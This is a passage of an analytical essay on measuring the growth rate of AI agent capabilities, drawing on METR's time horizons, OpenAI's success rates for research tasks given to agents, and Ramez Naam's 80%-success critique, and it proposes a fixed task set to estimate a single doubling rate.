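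METR concluded that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker at judgement than at coding. One explanation is that reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable signal of success, which a computer can supply for code and mathematics but not for choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that the result didn't surprise him and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

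The result for evaluation design shows the level of performance clearly but tells us almost nothing about the rate of improvement. A model whose proposals improve from hopeless to almost useful still scores zero. With a pass mark that high, progress could go undetected for several model generations and then appear all at once, so a score of zero doesn't establish that judgement is improving more slowly than coding.

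METR has tried a finer measure, the "expenditure horizon", on an open-ended research problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...* defines it as the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. It estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run, and they started from an entry that contestants had already optimised heavily.

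GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the estimated horizons of the six models ranged from $0 to $3,300. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work. A doubling time can't be calculated from a horizon of zero, so estimating a rate will require models that start above zero. The human estimate is also very uncertain because it comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's guesses.

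The speedrun also helps with the ranking because it is a measured software series with no human time in it. Contestants cut the training time 33-fold in roughly two years from May 2024, which is a k of about 1.75 (5.7). That is faster than any of the 30 MIT domains and the long-run growth of the time horizon. One short burst in a narrow contest can't represent software in general, but it weakens the claim that a seven-month doubling is exceptional among software technologies.

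*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) divides judgement further, into choosing a question and designing a study. It compares AI proposals in political economy with published work by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Both tasks are part of one researcher's job, and an average over them would hide the difference. The paper also cites analyses in which AI's "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. Doubling every three months would give a k of 2.77, but a k for taste needs a scale with a true zero, which a comparison with human experts doesn't provide.

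### OpenAI's research assignments

OpenAI has published data on real work in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). The second gives success rates for tasks that OpenAI's researchers assign to coding agents. On tasks that OpenAI estimates would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

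These figures are for work that agents finish on their own, but Fortune (2026) reported from the September data that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI publishes no doubling time, so the rates below are calculated from its percentages. On METR's curve, the log-odds of success on a given task rise by the slope b each time the horizon doubles, so the number of doublings is the rise in log-odds divided by b. On the two-to-four-hour tasks, the log-odds rose by 1.05, from −1.21 to −0.16.

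OpenAI's own figures give b, because its two bands of task length are one doubling apart. The log-odds fell by 0.69 from the shorter band to the longer one in March and by 0.46 in October. With b = 0.69, the rise of 1.05 in log-odds over seven months equals 1.5 doublings, or one doubling every 4.6 months. With b = 0.46, it equals 2.3 doublings, or one every 3.1 months. These doubling times correspond to a k of 1.8 (6.0) and 2.7 (15). For the four-to-eight-hour tasks, the same method gives doubling times of 3.8 and 2.5 months.

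Benchmarks point to a similar pace. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, the horizon doubles every 3.7 months. On this reading, the rate from METR's tasks also holds for real research work, though at a lower level.

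### Naam's reading at 80% success

Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. He estimates the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time. For OpenAI he gets about 16 minutes, after raising the success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. For Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, he gets about nine minutes. Estimates from the Epoch index are 33 times higher than OpenAI's figure and 41 times higher than Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

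The gap in level weakens the ranking less than it seems to. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at one doubling every four months, and Naam acknowledges that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly. Part of the gap also comes from whose time is used to measure a task's length, since a specialist may be up to ten times faster than the people METR times. Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolations. The highest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times his figure for OpenAI and 27 times his figure for Google.

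The slower growth at 80% is the serious objection, and the fall in b shows how it can occur alongside fast growth at 50%. On METR's curve, the 80% horizon is 1.386 / b doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, so the gap is 2.0 doublings when b = 0.69 and 3.0 when b = 0.46. OpenAI's 50% horizon gained about 1.4 doublings between March and October, but the gap widened by 1.0, so the 80% horizon gained only about 0.4.

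The table extends the line through OpenAI's two bands to other success rates. It treats each band as a single length, 2.8 hours for the shorter and 5.7 hours for the longer.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time | k (annual factor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 hours | 18 hours | 2.9 months | 2.87 (17.6) |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months | 1.66 (5.2) |
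| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 0.44 (1.6) |

The agents would rank with METR's fastest figures at 20% success and beside memory chips, whose k is 0.43, at 80%. The exact values are not very reliable, especially at 80%, where the line is extrapolated to tasks ten times shorter than any in the two bands. If the October success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 31% instead of 35%, the 80% doubling time would be about five months. The agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is also partly luck, because his figure includes an upward adjustment and this one does not.

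Naam's adjustment points to one reason the curve might flatten. Some assignments fail whatever their length, because the request is unclear or a tool breaks. Suppose 15% of assignments fail this way. To reach 80% overall, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the rest. With b = 0.6, its 80% horizon is one-fifth as long as it would be without these failures, while its 50% horizon is two-thirds as long.

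A constant share of assignments that are bound to fail would lower the 80% horizon without slowing its growth, but a growing share would slow it. If the share rose from 10% to 15% in seven months, it would cancel 1.2 doublings of the 80% horizon but only 0.2 of the 50% horizon. If the horizon were really doubling every four months, it would then appear to double about every 12 months at 80% success and every 4.6 months at 50%. Researchers who trust their agents more may well give them vaguer requests, so a slow 80% trend could come from the requests as much as from the agents.

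METR's own tests showed a similar, though noisy, split. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for task horizon at 50% success, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that it did about as well as older models at 80%.

The right success rate depends on how the agent is used. A researcher who checks every result can use an agent that succeeds half the time, but someone who leaves the agent alone needs a higher rate. According to METR's January note, some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% before they are worth automating. This issue arises less often with physical figures of merit, because a battery's energy per kilogram doesn't have a separate growth rate for each level of reliability a buyer might want.

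### A changing mix of assignments

OpenAI warns that better models may not account for all of the rise in success, since its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Success rates differ enough between jobs for such a change to matter. Agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. If these jobs were equally long, the difference between 79% and 25% would equal four doublings of the horizon at b = 0.6, or 16 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

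If the mix went from all serving code to about two-fifths monitoring jobs and the rest serving code, the average would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the models. A change that large is unlikely in seven months, but a quarter of it would still add about five points to the October figure and make the doubling time look shorter than it is. The mix can also change in a way that makes the doubling time look longer, because researchers who have seen agents succeed may start to give them harder work.

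Success rates also differ across broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These figures cover one period, so they can't show whether the categories are improving at the same rate. Google's chart also covers a single period.

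The success rates leave out cost, which most physical figures of merit include. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. Much of the longer-term rise came from running more agents. Their working time per researcher rose from 0.5 eight-hour days in May to 5.7 in October, so total spending doesn't directly measure the cost of a completed task.

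### What would establish a single rate

A fixed set of real assignments would remove the effect of changes in the mix of tasks. OpenAI could keep the assignments its researchers gave to agents in March, have specialists time a sample of each kind, and run every later model on all of them. The set would need to include work that agents do well, such as monitoring, and work that they do badly, such as serving code and evaluation design. Tasks on a screen and in the physical world would have to come from elsewhere.

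A single rate would describe AI agents in general if k were equal, within error, for each kind of work and at both 50% and 80% success, even if the horizons differed by a factor of 100. If the rates were equal at 50% success but unequal at 80%, the shape of the success curve would be changing, and a ranking would have to state the success rate beside each k. If the rates differed between kinds of work, researchers would have to treat each kind as a separate domain, as they do batteries and capacitors.

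The experiment needn't be very large. A four-month doubling time produces 1.3 more doublings in a year than a seven-month one, a difference of about 0.8 in log-odds at b = 0.6. With 130 independent assignments of each kind and success rates near one half, the standard error of the change in log-odds would be about 0.25, small enough to tell the two rates apart. Judgement tasks would need graded scores instead of a pass mark, because k can't be estimated for a kind of work on which every model scores zero.
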